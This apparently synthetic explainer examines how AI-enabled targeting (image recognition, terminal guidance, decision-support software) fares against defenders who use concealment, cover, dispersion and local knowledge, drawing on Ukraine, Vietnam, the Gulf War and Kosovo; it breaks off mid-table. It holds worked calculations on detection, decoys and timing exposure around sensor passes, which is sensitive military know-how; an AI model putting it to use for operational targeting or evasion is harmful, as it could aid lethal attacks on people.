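# How AI-enabled military systems perform against defenders who use terrain and local knowledge

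## What are AI-enabled military systems, and what do terrain and local knowledge give a defender?

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor or planning tool in which a trained model helps find, identify, select or reach a target. Armies use such systems to search satellite pictures and drone video, draw up target lists and steer small drones through the last seconds of an attack. Defenders rely on older means such as woods, cellars, tunnels, nets and knowledge of the area. Soldiers and analysts disagree about how far AI-enabled systems can overcome these defences, and much of the debate concerns the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

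*Ukrainian drones chase two Russian tank crewmen through Serebrianskyi forest*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, describes footage from SIGNUM, a drone battalion in eastern Ukraine. Drones follow two Russian crewmen as they run for the trees, and the pilots also spot and hit a carefully camouflaged armoured vehicle under the canopy. The drones plainly won this small encounter, but the battalion chose which footage to publish and may have left out vehicles the drones missed. The pilots were also human, and Censor.NET credits their skill as well as aerial reconnaissance, in what it calls one of the most difficult sectors of the front because of the dense vegetation. The general question is whether modern military technology, especially AI-enabled systems, gives a decisive advantage over defenders who rely on terrain, skill and knowledge of their own ground.

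"Defender" here means whoever holds the ground at the time. In that forest it was the Russian army, though Russia was the invader in the war as a whole. The term is not a judgment about who is in the right or who has the better machines. Experts interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN for *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 saw no fundamental difference between Ukrainian and Russian military AI, though one said Russia was a step or two behind in certain areas.

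### The kill chain

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, deciding on, striking and assessing a target. AI is a recent addition, and models now do some work at every step. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022), citing the US Air Force's secretary, dates the service's first use of AI to help identify targets in a live operation to September 2021.

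**Finding** targets largely means sorting images. Fixed-wing drones along the front in Ukraine generate more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025). That is far more than a staff could watch carefully, so a model goes through the frames and flags those a person should check. American software does the same with satellite images. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes algorithms that pick out missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and post each detection to the whole staff in real time. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* cites 2025 ministry figures for Avengers, a Ukrainian program that could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and took 2.2 seconds per object. That percentage covers only equipment that appears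 in the video, so a gun in a barn that no camera recorded does not lower it. A detection rate alone also leaves out false alarms, so a model could score highly even if it labelled many bushes as tanks.

**Identifying** means working out what the object is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for its study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The study found that the range of recognition software on drones had increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. It also reports that the software can counter camouflage that deceives the human eye, but has difficulty tracking camouflaged targets. Both may well be true, since camouflage ranges from a coat of paint to branches over a dug-in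 vehicle. **Tracking**, the next step, means following the same object from frame to frame while it moves and passes behind things.

At the **deciding** step, the software proposes and ranks options. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, lists AI tools that merge intelligence reports, suggest and prioritise courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of an artillery officer whose screen shows likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to fire on them. The best-known American product is the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000. The software lets a staff process targets faster, but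 whether a launcher's listed location is still correct depends on the earlier steps.

**Striking** uses AI at two stages. On the way to the target, if jamming blocks satellite positioning, software compares an onboard camera's view of the ground with a stored map and corrects the course. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company does this for the final correction. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles also matched the terrain below them to maps in their computers, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. In the last stretch of flight, terminal guidance software steers a drone to a target a person has chosen, even if the radio link is lost. According to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the hardware can be as little as a camera and a chip in a module that soldiers attach to a small drone.

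**Assessing** is the last step, and it helps someone decide whether to strike again. Models analyse satellite and drone imagery for damage. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, this analysis also helps estimate what recovery will require.

Each step in a kill chain depends on the ones before it, so their chances of success multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps up to the strike succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked. The whole attempt then succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. If good hiding cuts the chance of finding the target to 20%, the total drops to about 13%, and a weapon that never misses raises it only to about 15%. Improving a step that is already reliable does little while another step usually fails. Errors also pass from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, speaking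 about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws.

### How a recognition model learns

Much of this relies on supervised learning. People collect images and label them "truck", "tank" or "nothing of interest". The model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixels into a probability for each label. The weights start out arbitrary, so the model might at first give "truck" a probability of only 0.1 for an image of a truck. The training program then computes a penalty, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The penalty here is about 2.3, and it would have been about 0.1 if the probability had been 0.9. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then moves on to the next image. After many repetitions,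 engineers test the model on labelled images they kept out of training.

An image-recognition algorithm learns to identify a truck from example images, not from a written rule. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (2026) that the algorithm comes to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman described it to UNN as comparing the camera image with examples loaded beforehand. His description is loose, since the drone needs to carry only the weights shaped by the training photographs, but he is right that recognition depends on those examples. Engineers also deliberately keep the categories narrow. De Cubber says a model trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses.

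The system outputs a score, and someone must set the threshold above which it reports a target. With a lower threshold, the system detects more half-hidden vehicles but also mistakes more bushes for targets.

Training these systems can take a lot of labelled data. A team of specialists in Ukraine continuously annotates new combat video, and RBC-Ukraine reported in June 2026 on a company library of more than 500,000 hours of recordings with preliminary labels. For the drones themselves, however, CSIS found that Ukrainian firms often use small datasets to train small models that run on cheap chips and that engineers can retrain quickly when the battlefield changes. Models need retraining because their accuracy can fall when the scene differs from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. In Probasco's study, American soldiers saw an algorithm perform worse when the weather changed.

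All of this is harder on land than at sea or in the air. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* argues that conventional software cannot keep up with the unbounded variety of terrain and human behaviour on land, because programmers must foresee each situation. It is optimistic about AI because a learning system can generalise from past cases to new ones. But defenders exploit the same variety. Whether AI's ability to generalise outweighs the defender's advantage is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a desert road and a wood.

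### Remote control, assistance and autonomy

Autonomy is how much of a task a machine carries out without a human acting or approving. Under remote control, a person flies a drone from launch to impact. Under assisted control, software handles some tasks while a person picks or approves the target. A fully autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without human approval.

A machine can be unmanned without being autonomous, though people often confuse the two. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian positions using dozens of ground robots and first-person-view drones (small aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera) and no infantry. According to CSIS, operators controlled the machines remotely by hand. Remote control is also labor-intensive and fragile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, counts three to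 six people behind a typical strike by a single drone and notes that jamming, distance or terrain can cut the control link.

Most of the AI that armies use today assists human operators. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026), a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" and lists automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual locking. The American-made Hornet attack drone is near the more autonomous end of this range. RFE/RL reports that an operator selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology programme, insists that a human authorises every strike. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons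 expert at the defence publisher Janes who describes greater autonomy, with hundreds of drones launched towards a rough area over 100 miles away and AI directing them onto targets as they find them. These accounts are compatible only if the drones stay in contact with an operator who approves each target.

Definitions of autonomy also vary. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's rule, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a human "on the loop", who monitors and can override them, but not those with a human "in the loop", who must act before the strike. No agreed international definition exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CSIS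 states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but a few pages later it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement uses a stricter test, which requires the machine to plan its route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it.

Bloomberg reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that US targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The shift both hurts and helps a defender. A hill that blocks the pilot's radio signal doesn't stop a drone that no longer needs a pilot. But such a drone relies entirely on its recognition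 model, so if it mistakes a haystack for a truck, no one is there to notice the error.

### What the ground gives a defender

Concealment is anything that prevents detection or recognition, such as foliage, fog, nets or civilian surroundings. The trees in Serebrianskyi concealed the armoured vehicle, but only for a time. Concealment makes targets harder to find and identify, the steps where AI does most of its sorting.

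Cover is anything that stops or weakens a weapon's effect, such as rock, earth or concrete. A command post in a deep cellar has cover even if the attacker knows its location. A camouflage net is not cover, because it hides a gun but would not stop a bullet. Cover protects against the strike itself, and better recognition software does not weaken that protection. It also makes the damage somewhat harder to assess afterwards, because an overhead camera shows the rubble but not the room beneath it.

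Dispersion means spreading forces out so that an attacker can't find or destroy many of them at once. A hundred soldiers in one barracks are a single target, but if they spread out in pairs along several tree lines, the attacker has to run the whole kill chain fifty times. This strains the deciding and striking steps, which are limited by staff time and munitions. Dispersion also appears to be the protection that AI threatens most directly, since cheap drones and a 20-person targeting cell reduce the money and staff time needed for each run.

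Local knowledge is what people who live or train in a place know about its ground, routes, habits and people, much of it never written down. It mostly makes the other three work better. Someone who knows which forest track will still bear a truck after a week of rain can move when and where the attacker does not expect it, which breaks tracking. Knowledge of ground covers slopes, fords, cellars and mud, and an outsider with satellites and enough time can acquire a fair amount of it. Knowledge of people covers who belongs in a village, who is visiting and why the market is empty. It matters for identifying and deciding, because a camera can show a man with a pickup truck without showing whether he is a fighter or a civilian.

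Defenders can hold ground without knowing it well. The Russian crewmen in the forest were defending a position far from home, and had presumably learned whatever they knew of the place during the war. Local knowledge can also feed an AI-enabled kill chain. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, takes in drone video, satellite images and reports that civilians submit through a chatbot, eVorog. A villager might, for example, report an unfamiliar column of trucks.

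### Decisive at which level?

A decisive advantage is one large enough to settle an outcome, so a claim of decisive advantage means little unless it specifies which outcome. An engagement is a single fight lasting minutes or hours, such as drones attacking a vehicle under trees. A campaign is a series of linked operations with one aim over weeks or months, such as the Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. A war is the whole contest, and its political outcome is who governs which territory and on what terms the fighting stops.

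People regularly use evidence about one level to argue about another. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, whom Teslova quotes, argues that Ukraine's drones are pushing Russian logistics farther from the front and that the conflict is therefore "not a stalemate". The first claim is about a campaign, and the second is close to a claim about the war. The reported figure of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, which RUSI discusses, is a count of strikes. Conclusions about the campaign would require further evidence about what those targets were and what Iran could still do without them, and conclusions about the war would require more evidence still.

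## How do hiding and dispersion blunt a better-equipped attacker?

The best-known argument that skilled troops can blunt superior weapons comes from Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University. In *Military Power* (2004), he tries to explain who wins battles and campaigns for territory on land. He doesn't extend the theory to who wins wars, because a weak but determined state can outlast a strong one. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), earlier explanations credited victory to larger numbers, better technology or more skilful use of what an army had. Biddle puts most weight on skill, which he calls force employment.

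### Biddle's argument

Biddle argues that by 1914 guns had become so deadly that crossing open ground in massed formation was close to suicide. Later inventions have mostly increased the range at which weapons can kill exposed soldiers or destroy exposed vehicles.

Biddle's second premise is that armies can control how exposed they are by using a set of methods he calls the modern system. Troops use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small groups that make their own decisions. Some fire to suppress the enemy while others move, and infantry, armour and artillery protect one another. Commanders arrange positions in depth, hold reserves and concentrate forces only at chosen points.

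The third premise is that many armies can't hide and disperse. One competent officer can lead a column down a road, but thirty scattered squads each need a competent sergeant. A ruler who fears a coup may also not want sergeants who think for themselves.

If the premises hold, better weapons hurt unskilled armies far more than skilled ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new missile raises the chance of destroying an exposed vehicle from 40% to 80%. An unskilled army that leaves half its vehicles exposed now loses 40% of its vehicles instead of 20%. A skilled army that exposes only 5% loses 4% instead of 2%. Someone who studied only the unskilled army would conclude that the missile had revolutionized warfare, so the results of any test of the theory depend heavily on which battles it includes.

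Biddle's conclusion depends on armies still being able to hide. In the same calculation, a better missile doesn't change the 5%, but a sensor that sees through nets and leaves might raise it to 25%, and the skilled army would then lose a fifth of its vehicles. Biddle expected hiding to work against twenty-first-century sensors too, but most of his evidence comes from the twentieth century.

Biddle ranks force employment above both numbers and technology for the twentieth century. A review that shares his book's title, *Military Power* (2005), describes force employment as having as big a role as those two factors. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it would still make a count of tanks and missiles a poor guide to who will win. Either claim needs a way to judge an army's skill before the battle, because anyone can call the loser unskilled afterwards.

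Biddle applied the argument to drones in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany, whose factories kept replacing losses, lost 113% of its opening stock in 1943, and Britain lost 98% in four days at Amiens in 1918. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones finding its targets, had inflicted about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees this rise as part of a long, steady trend, and thinks dispersion, cover and concealment explain why the new weapons did not break it.

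I would not lean too hard on those numbers.

Eight casualties per hundred rounds is still four times the First World War figure. The figure of eight relies on the Ukrainian ministry's estimate of Russian casualties and assumes that artillery caused 85% of them. Tank losses also depend on how often commanders risk their tanks. If drones kept tanks away from the front, losses would fall even though drones had changed the battle. The data stop in mid-2023, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) cites reports that small first-person-view drones now cause half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

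### The case that hiding is failing

The rival view is called the revolution in military affairs. Greenwood, in *What Military Revolution?*, defines this as new technology combined with new operational concepts and organisation, which together fundamentally change how armies fight. Among current advocates, Zagorodnyuk argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that Ukraine is driving a change of doctrine. Kasapoğlu argues in *Ukraine's Drone War* that constant surveillance and precise weapons have changed both manoeuvre and attrition.

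Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, is doubtful. He recalls six inventions, from dynamite to the atom bomb, whose effects Biddle thought military thinkers had overestimated. That record is a reason for caution, though it can't show that the next claim is wrong too. Antonio Salinas and Jason Levay, who had earlier proclaimed a drone revolution, revised some of their views in War on the Rocks. They cite the historian Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry, and ask whether drones dominate because their opponents are similarly weak, an idea close to Biddle's position.

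*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) poses a more direct challenge. It examines attacks meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. States have long protected those forces by concealing them and by hardening them, which means burying them under concrete and steel. Concealment has usually been cheaper, according to the forum post *AI and ISR*, because nobody needs to harden a weapon the enemy can't find. Lieber and Press argue that computers have undercut both methods, since accurate weapons can defeat hardening and remote sensing can defeat concealment. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas responded in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) connects the nuclear problem with the conventional one, because the same search methods serve both.

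A nuclear first strike demands a much higher success rate than a conventional campaign. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Ten surviving nuclear missiles could be a catastrophe for the attacker, while ten surviving conventional launchers might be a minor nuisance. Better sensing could therefore transform a conventional campaign long before it made a nuclear first strike safe. Assuming independence favors the defender, since one broken code might reveal every launcher at once.

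Dumitru Minzarari, a former Moldovan defence official, starts from a premise much like Biddle's but reaches a very different conclusion. In *From Deception to Attrition*, published in War on the Rocks, he argues that combat depends on "lethal exposure", meaning whether a force is within the enemy's range and whether the enemy knows where it is. In his example, a force of 30 units facing 100 must destroy more than about 3.3 enemy units for each one it loses in order to win.

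A model that Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War gives a rough estimate of how well a smaller force must hide to win. It assumes that each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces, and a and b are the rates at which one unit of each destroys enemy units, then A falls at the rate bB and B falls at the rate aA. The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant, so force B wins only if bB² is larger than aA². For 30 units to beat 100, b/a must be more than (100/30)², or about 11. With equal weapons, the smaller force would have to hide so well that the larger one's fire was less than about an eleventh as effective as its own. Few forces could manage that in a single open fight, but ambushing a small part of the larger force requires a much smaller advantage.

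Minzarari expects AI to manage exposure better than human commanders because it can decide faster and search more options. He points to Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players without seeing their cards. But poker has fixed rules and a known deck, while a commander may not know how many launchers exist. Minzarari assumes that better sensors will supply the missing data, but defenders hide to keep sensors from collecting it. A defender could also use the same software to stay hidden.

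### Hiders and finders

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework that fits both camps' claims. It describes air warfare since the 1960s as a contest in which each side must hide and find at the same time. Aircraft search for ground targets while avoiding radar, and air defences search the sky while hiding from aircraft. Missiles have made being detected so dangerous that skill at hiding and finding matters more than any one machine.

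An aircraft has almost no cover and stands out against the sky, while a launcher on the ground can hide among trees, buildings and other vehicles. Deserts offer the launcher much less concealment than forests or cities. Unlike an infantry squad, an air-defence crew also has to transmit radar signals to search for aircraft, and these give away its position. The crew can switch the radar off to stay hidden, but then it can't use the radar to find aircraft.

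Calcara and colleagues tested their account against wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, they found that drones were effective only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents. The study covers medium-altitude drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so its findings may not apply to one-kilogram drones, which are harder to spot and cheap to replace. *The drone revolution?* also objects that sorting analysts into believers and sceptics leaves little room for views in between.

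Detection is a statistical problem in which a radar operator or a model must separate an object from its background while limiting both misses and false alarms. According to Calcara and colleagues, a library of enemy radar signatures reduces misses, and a large stock of data about the surroundings reduces false alarms. An attacker who has studied only the enemy's equipment therefore lacks the data that would reduce false alarms.

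### When targets are rare

False alarms matter most when real targets are scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area contains 100 missile launchers and 9,900 similar objects, such as lorries and sheds. A detector catches 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It produces 90 true flags and 198 false ones, so only 90 of 288 flags, or 31%, are real. The general formula is:

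share of flags that are real = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)

Detecting more launchers barely increases the share of flags that are real launchers. Raising the detection rate to 99% lifts that share only to 33%, because the 198 false flags remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% instead lifts it to 48%. An engineer who wants more trustworthy flags should usually work on reducing how often the system mistakes sheds for launchers.

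If the defender adds 100 decoys that fool the detector as often as real launchers do, the decoys produce 90 more false flags, and the share of flags that are real falls from 31% to 24%. If the defender instead conceals the launchers with nets that cut the detection rate to 30%, only 13% of flags are real and the detector misses 70 launchers.

The attacker can check each flag with a second sensor. If that sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 81 launchers and only about four ordinary objects pass both checks, so about 95% of the remaining flags are launchers, a large improvement. Decoys that fool both sensors would cut that share to about 49%, however. The two sensors may also make the same mistakes, since a shed that looks like a launcher to one camera may well look like one to another.

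An attacker with enough cheap drones might strike every flag. If every strike requires a large missile, striking 288 flags for 90 launchers is a poor use of money. But Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones achieve 13 times as much for the money. Striking every flag only makes sense if the false flags are empty sheds or decoys, and some may be civilian lorries with drivers inside.

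### Minutes in the open

Mobile launchers also protect themselves by staying visible only briefly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a launcher comes out for 10 minutes, a sensor checks the area every 30 minutes, and a strike arrives 4 minutes after a sighting. Assume too that each check spots any visible launcher and that a strike always hits a launcher that is still there. For the strike to arrive in time, the sensor must check during the launcher's first 6 minutes in the open. If the launcher comes out at a random moment, the chance of a hit is (10 − 4)/30, or 20%.

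In general the chance is (time visible − strike delay) ÷ time between looks. It can't exceed 100%, and it is zero if the delay is as long as the time visible. Small changes in the three numbers have very different effects:

| Launcher visible | Strike delay | Sensor looks every | Chance of a hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 min | 4 min | 30 min | 20% |
| 10 min | 1 min | 30 min | 30% |
| 10 min | 4 min | 6 min | 100% |
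| 5 min | 4 min | 30 min | 3% |
| 5 min | 1 min | 30 min | 13% |
| 5 min | 4 min | 6 min | 17% |
| 5 min | 1 min | 6 min | 67% |

Faster processing that cuts the attacker's delay from 4 minutes to 1 raises the chance of hitting a launcher visible for 10 minutes from 20% to 30%. Even an instant strike would reach only 33%, because two times out of three the launcher appears and leaves between looks. Only more sensing removes that limit. Speed matters more against a quicker crew. If the launcher is visible for 5 minutes, an attacker with a 4-minute delay has a 3% chance, and cutting the delay to 1 minute makes a hit four times as likely. If the crew needs only 4 minutes, an attacker with a 4-minute delay can't hit the launcher even by watching continuously.

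So an attacker needs both more looks and a shorter delay. AI can shorten the delay directly, but it can add looks only where cameras are already recording video that nobody has time to watch, as with much of Ukraine's drone footage.

Assuming that the crew comes out at a random moment favours the attacker. If the crew knows that a satellite passes every 30 minutes, it can come out just after one pass and be back under cover well before the next, so its chance of being hit is zero however short the strike delay. It could not time its exposure this way if drones flew over at irregular intervals.

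### What hiding costs the defender

Staying hidden burdens a defender even when no one is hit, most obviously by slowing movement. Air Force Times' *A drone ‘war is more silent and more deadly’* describes Ukrainian soldiers near Kharkiv who drive by the light of a hand torch and cover the last kilometre or two from memory. Hundreds of men hang nets over the roads, and others wait at the roadside with drone detectors and shotguns, so they are not available to fight elsewhere. Driving from memory also requires knowing the road, so newly arrived troops presumably have more difficulty.

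Dispersion makes it harder to mass fire and troops. Davis argues that an army needs mass to take or defend an objective, but that mass draws fire on a battlefield full of cheap drones. He combines Lanchester's equations, which assume continuous fire and favour concentrated forces, with the naval researcher Wayne Hughes's model of missiles that arrive in salvos. Hughes found that a weaker but well-dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one with fewer ships if it struck effectively first. Davis treats drones as salvo weapons, so troops should stay spread out while enemy drones can reach them. They should gather quickly once they have suppressed those drones and scatter again after the fight, although every gathering takes time and risks detection.

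Dispersion also makes command harder, because scattered units need to communicate and their radios can reveal where they are. Calcara and colleagues describe radio silence, limits on radar emissions and constant relocation as burdensome, dangerous and difficult. They use the term "virtual attrition" for the harm a threat does by changing the enemy's behaviour. During the Vietnam War, for example, surface-to-air missiles forced American aircraft to fly lower, where anti-aircraft guns could reach them.

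A count of destroyed launchers leaves out virtual attrition, the suppression of launchers that survive by staying hidden. A launcher with a 20% chance of being hit each time it comes out lasts five outings on average, and one with a 30% chance lasts just over three. A commander can save a launcher by leaving it in a tunnel, but then it doesn't fire, so the attacker has suppressed it without finding it, at least for as long as the surveillance continues. Iran's missile crews also had to choose between hiding and firing in 2026.

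These drawbacks are worst for the side that has to move. A defender who only needs to hold a village can accept slow supplies and sparse fire for months, while attacking troops must eventually leave cover and gather. The defender's advantage shrinks when it needs to retake lost ground or keep up steady missile fire.

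## What happened when earlier sensors and precision weapons met hidden defenders?

The US Air Force used automatic sensors to hunt hidden trucks half a century before it used AI to pick targets. The trucks ran along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads in southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. Unlike today's targeting, that campaign and the later ones described here did not depend on trained models, but the same steps of the kill chain had to work.

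### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The system, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes its three parts: sensors that aircraft dropped along the trail, other aircraft that relayed the signals, and a surveillance centre that received them. Some sensors picked up sound and others ground vibrations. A convoy set off several sensors in turn, and analysts could use the intervals between signals to calculate its speed, predict where it would be a few minutes later, and send a gunship there. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, quotes a general who said the delay in locating traffic was under five minutes.

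North Vietnamese engineers cut bypasses around bombed stretches and roofed the roads with vines, branches and potted plants. They built bridges just below the surface of streams and floated fuel drums down rivers. Drivers learned to run convoys in the late afternoon, after the day's aircraft had left and before the gunships could safely arrive. The gunships were painted black, so they showed up against a pale sky. One North Vietnamese general said his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived less steeply to drop sensors. Troops could then search for the sensor and destroy it, avoid it or perhaps play a recording of truck noises near it.

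For the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force first reported 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged. Its own analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time, and North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. Some trucks may have been repaired and hit again, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the air force responsible, said that claims had at times been double the entire truck inventory. Photo interpreters who checked video from the gunships could verify no more than half the reported hits. Overclaiming had begun by November 1967, when, according to a CIA memo, the US ambassador in Laos expected the trail's whole truck fleet to be gone by the end of the year if the current rate of success continued.

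Estimates of how much cargo got through were also unreliable. The Air Force's first figure for the 1970–71 season was 11.7%, and Momyer later thought it was about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had run an office analysing the war for the Pentagon, believed that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. His figure covers the campaign more broadly, so the three aren't strictly comparable, but the wide spread shows how little anyone could measure from the air.

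Part of the trouble was that staff could not use what the sensors detected. According to a wartime report by Project CHECO, an Air Force history programme, the surveillance centre passed only about 4% of the truck movements it processed in one campaign to the airborne command post. The command post passed about an eighth of those to a strike aircraft or the controller guiding it, or about one in 200 of the movements processed. Sensor data also reached aircraft by other routes, but modern software could relieve this kind of bottleneck.

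Software would have helped less with roads the Americans hadn't found. Aircrews could usefully place sensors only along routes that analysts had already identified, and the whole network may have reached 12,000 miles of roads and trails. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, trucks and artillery whose movement south the Americans had largely missed. An Air Force analyst, C. V. Sturdevant, concluded that much of this equipment had probably travelled at least partly on roads missing from American maps.

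Nalty thinks the sensors were useful in some settings. In early 1968 the Air Force diverted some to the successful defence of Khe Sanh, a Marine base, where the attackers had to approach a known place. He suggests that they might also work well in a desert. In Laos the system cost more than $2 billion to set up, including guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year to run. He judges that it made the war harder for North Vietnam to wage but didn't stop it.

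### Launchers and tanks in the Iraqi desert

The 1991 Gulf War was close to a test of Nalty's suggestion. Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck-mounted launchers, which coalition aircraft hunted across open desert.

According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), an independent study commissioned by the US Air Force, the planners appear to have made three assumptions. They expected Iraq to fire first from fixed sites, which bombers could destroy in the opening hours. They expected mobile crews to follow Soviet practice and spend several hours setting up, giving off recognisable signals. They also didn't expect decoys to be much of a problem. All three assumptions were wrong. Iraq never used its known fixed launchers in the west. According to SOF News' *Desert Storm*, its mobile crews camouflaged their vehicles, moved at night, left quickly after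 firing and put out sophisticated decoys.

Even a prompt report of a launch left pilots with a large area to search. A Pentagon study cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* estimated that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, so pilots would have to search a circle of about 78 square miles. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after 20 minutes at the same speed it would be about 314 square miles. Roads and soft sand would have narrowed the search somewhat, but the launcher crews knew better than the pilots which tracks would carry a heavy truck.

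Aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to *Scud War, Round Two* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. American commanders said they had knocked out 16 mobile launchers, Time reported, while Iraq said they had not hit any. After the war, Iraq declared 19 mobile launchers to the United Nations. Inspectors destroyed ten and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine themselves, so aircraft had destroyed none of these. American intelligence had estimated a total in the mid-thirties before the war, so aircraft may have destroyed some launchers that Iraq never declared, but the inspectors found no hard evidence of this.

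The hunt may still have protected people. GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's online archive of Gulf War documents, credits it with cutting launches from about five a day in the first ten days to one a day over the last 33. At the original pace Iraq would have fired around 215 missiles, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey counts 88. This looks like the virtual attrition that Calcara and colleagues describe. How much of the drop the aircraft caused is unclear, since Iraq may also have been saving missiles. One of the late launches killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran.

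Iraq's tanks did far worse than its launchers against the same air forces in much the same desert. Crews had dug the tanks into the sand, but after sunset the metal stayed warmer than the ground around it and stood out in infrared sights. Aircraft bombed the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait for over five weeks before the coalition's ground forces attacked and drove it out in about 100 hours. In one engagement, at a map line called 73 Easting, an American cavalry troop destroyed roughly 28 tanks in 23 minutes. Its gunners used thermal sights to see through blowing sand, while the Iraqis mostly could not see them.

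The Gulf War is one of the best cases for sensors and precision weapons, which were decisive in the campaign. The Gulf War Air Power Survey acknowledges that the number of tanks aircraft destroyed before the ground attack remains open to dispute. Analysts also disagree about why the ground battle was so one-sided. Biddle pointed out in a 1996 article that Iraq's Republican Guard had built loose sand walls around its tanks, which showed attackers where the tanks were and were too soft to stop a tank round. The Guard also failed to post sentries far enough forward to warn the crews. US Marines with older tanks suffered few losses too, which suggests that thermal sights alone don't explain the result. Biddle argued that the new equipment let the Americans exploit Iraqi mistakes on a scale that older equipment would not have allowed.

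Unlike the launchers, the tanks also had to stay and hold a line against an army. A launcher crew needed only a few minutes in the open, at a time and place it chose.

### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo, and sent in no ground forces until the bombing ended. What the aircraft hit is still disputed.

| Target | Pentagon's claim | NATO's later assessment | Wrecks found |
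| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | about 120 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 26 (14 tanks, 12 self-propelled guns) |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 12 or 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

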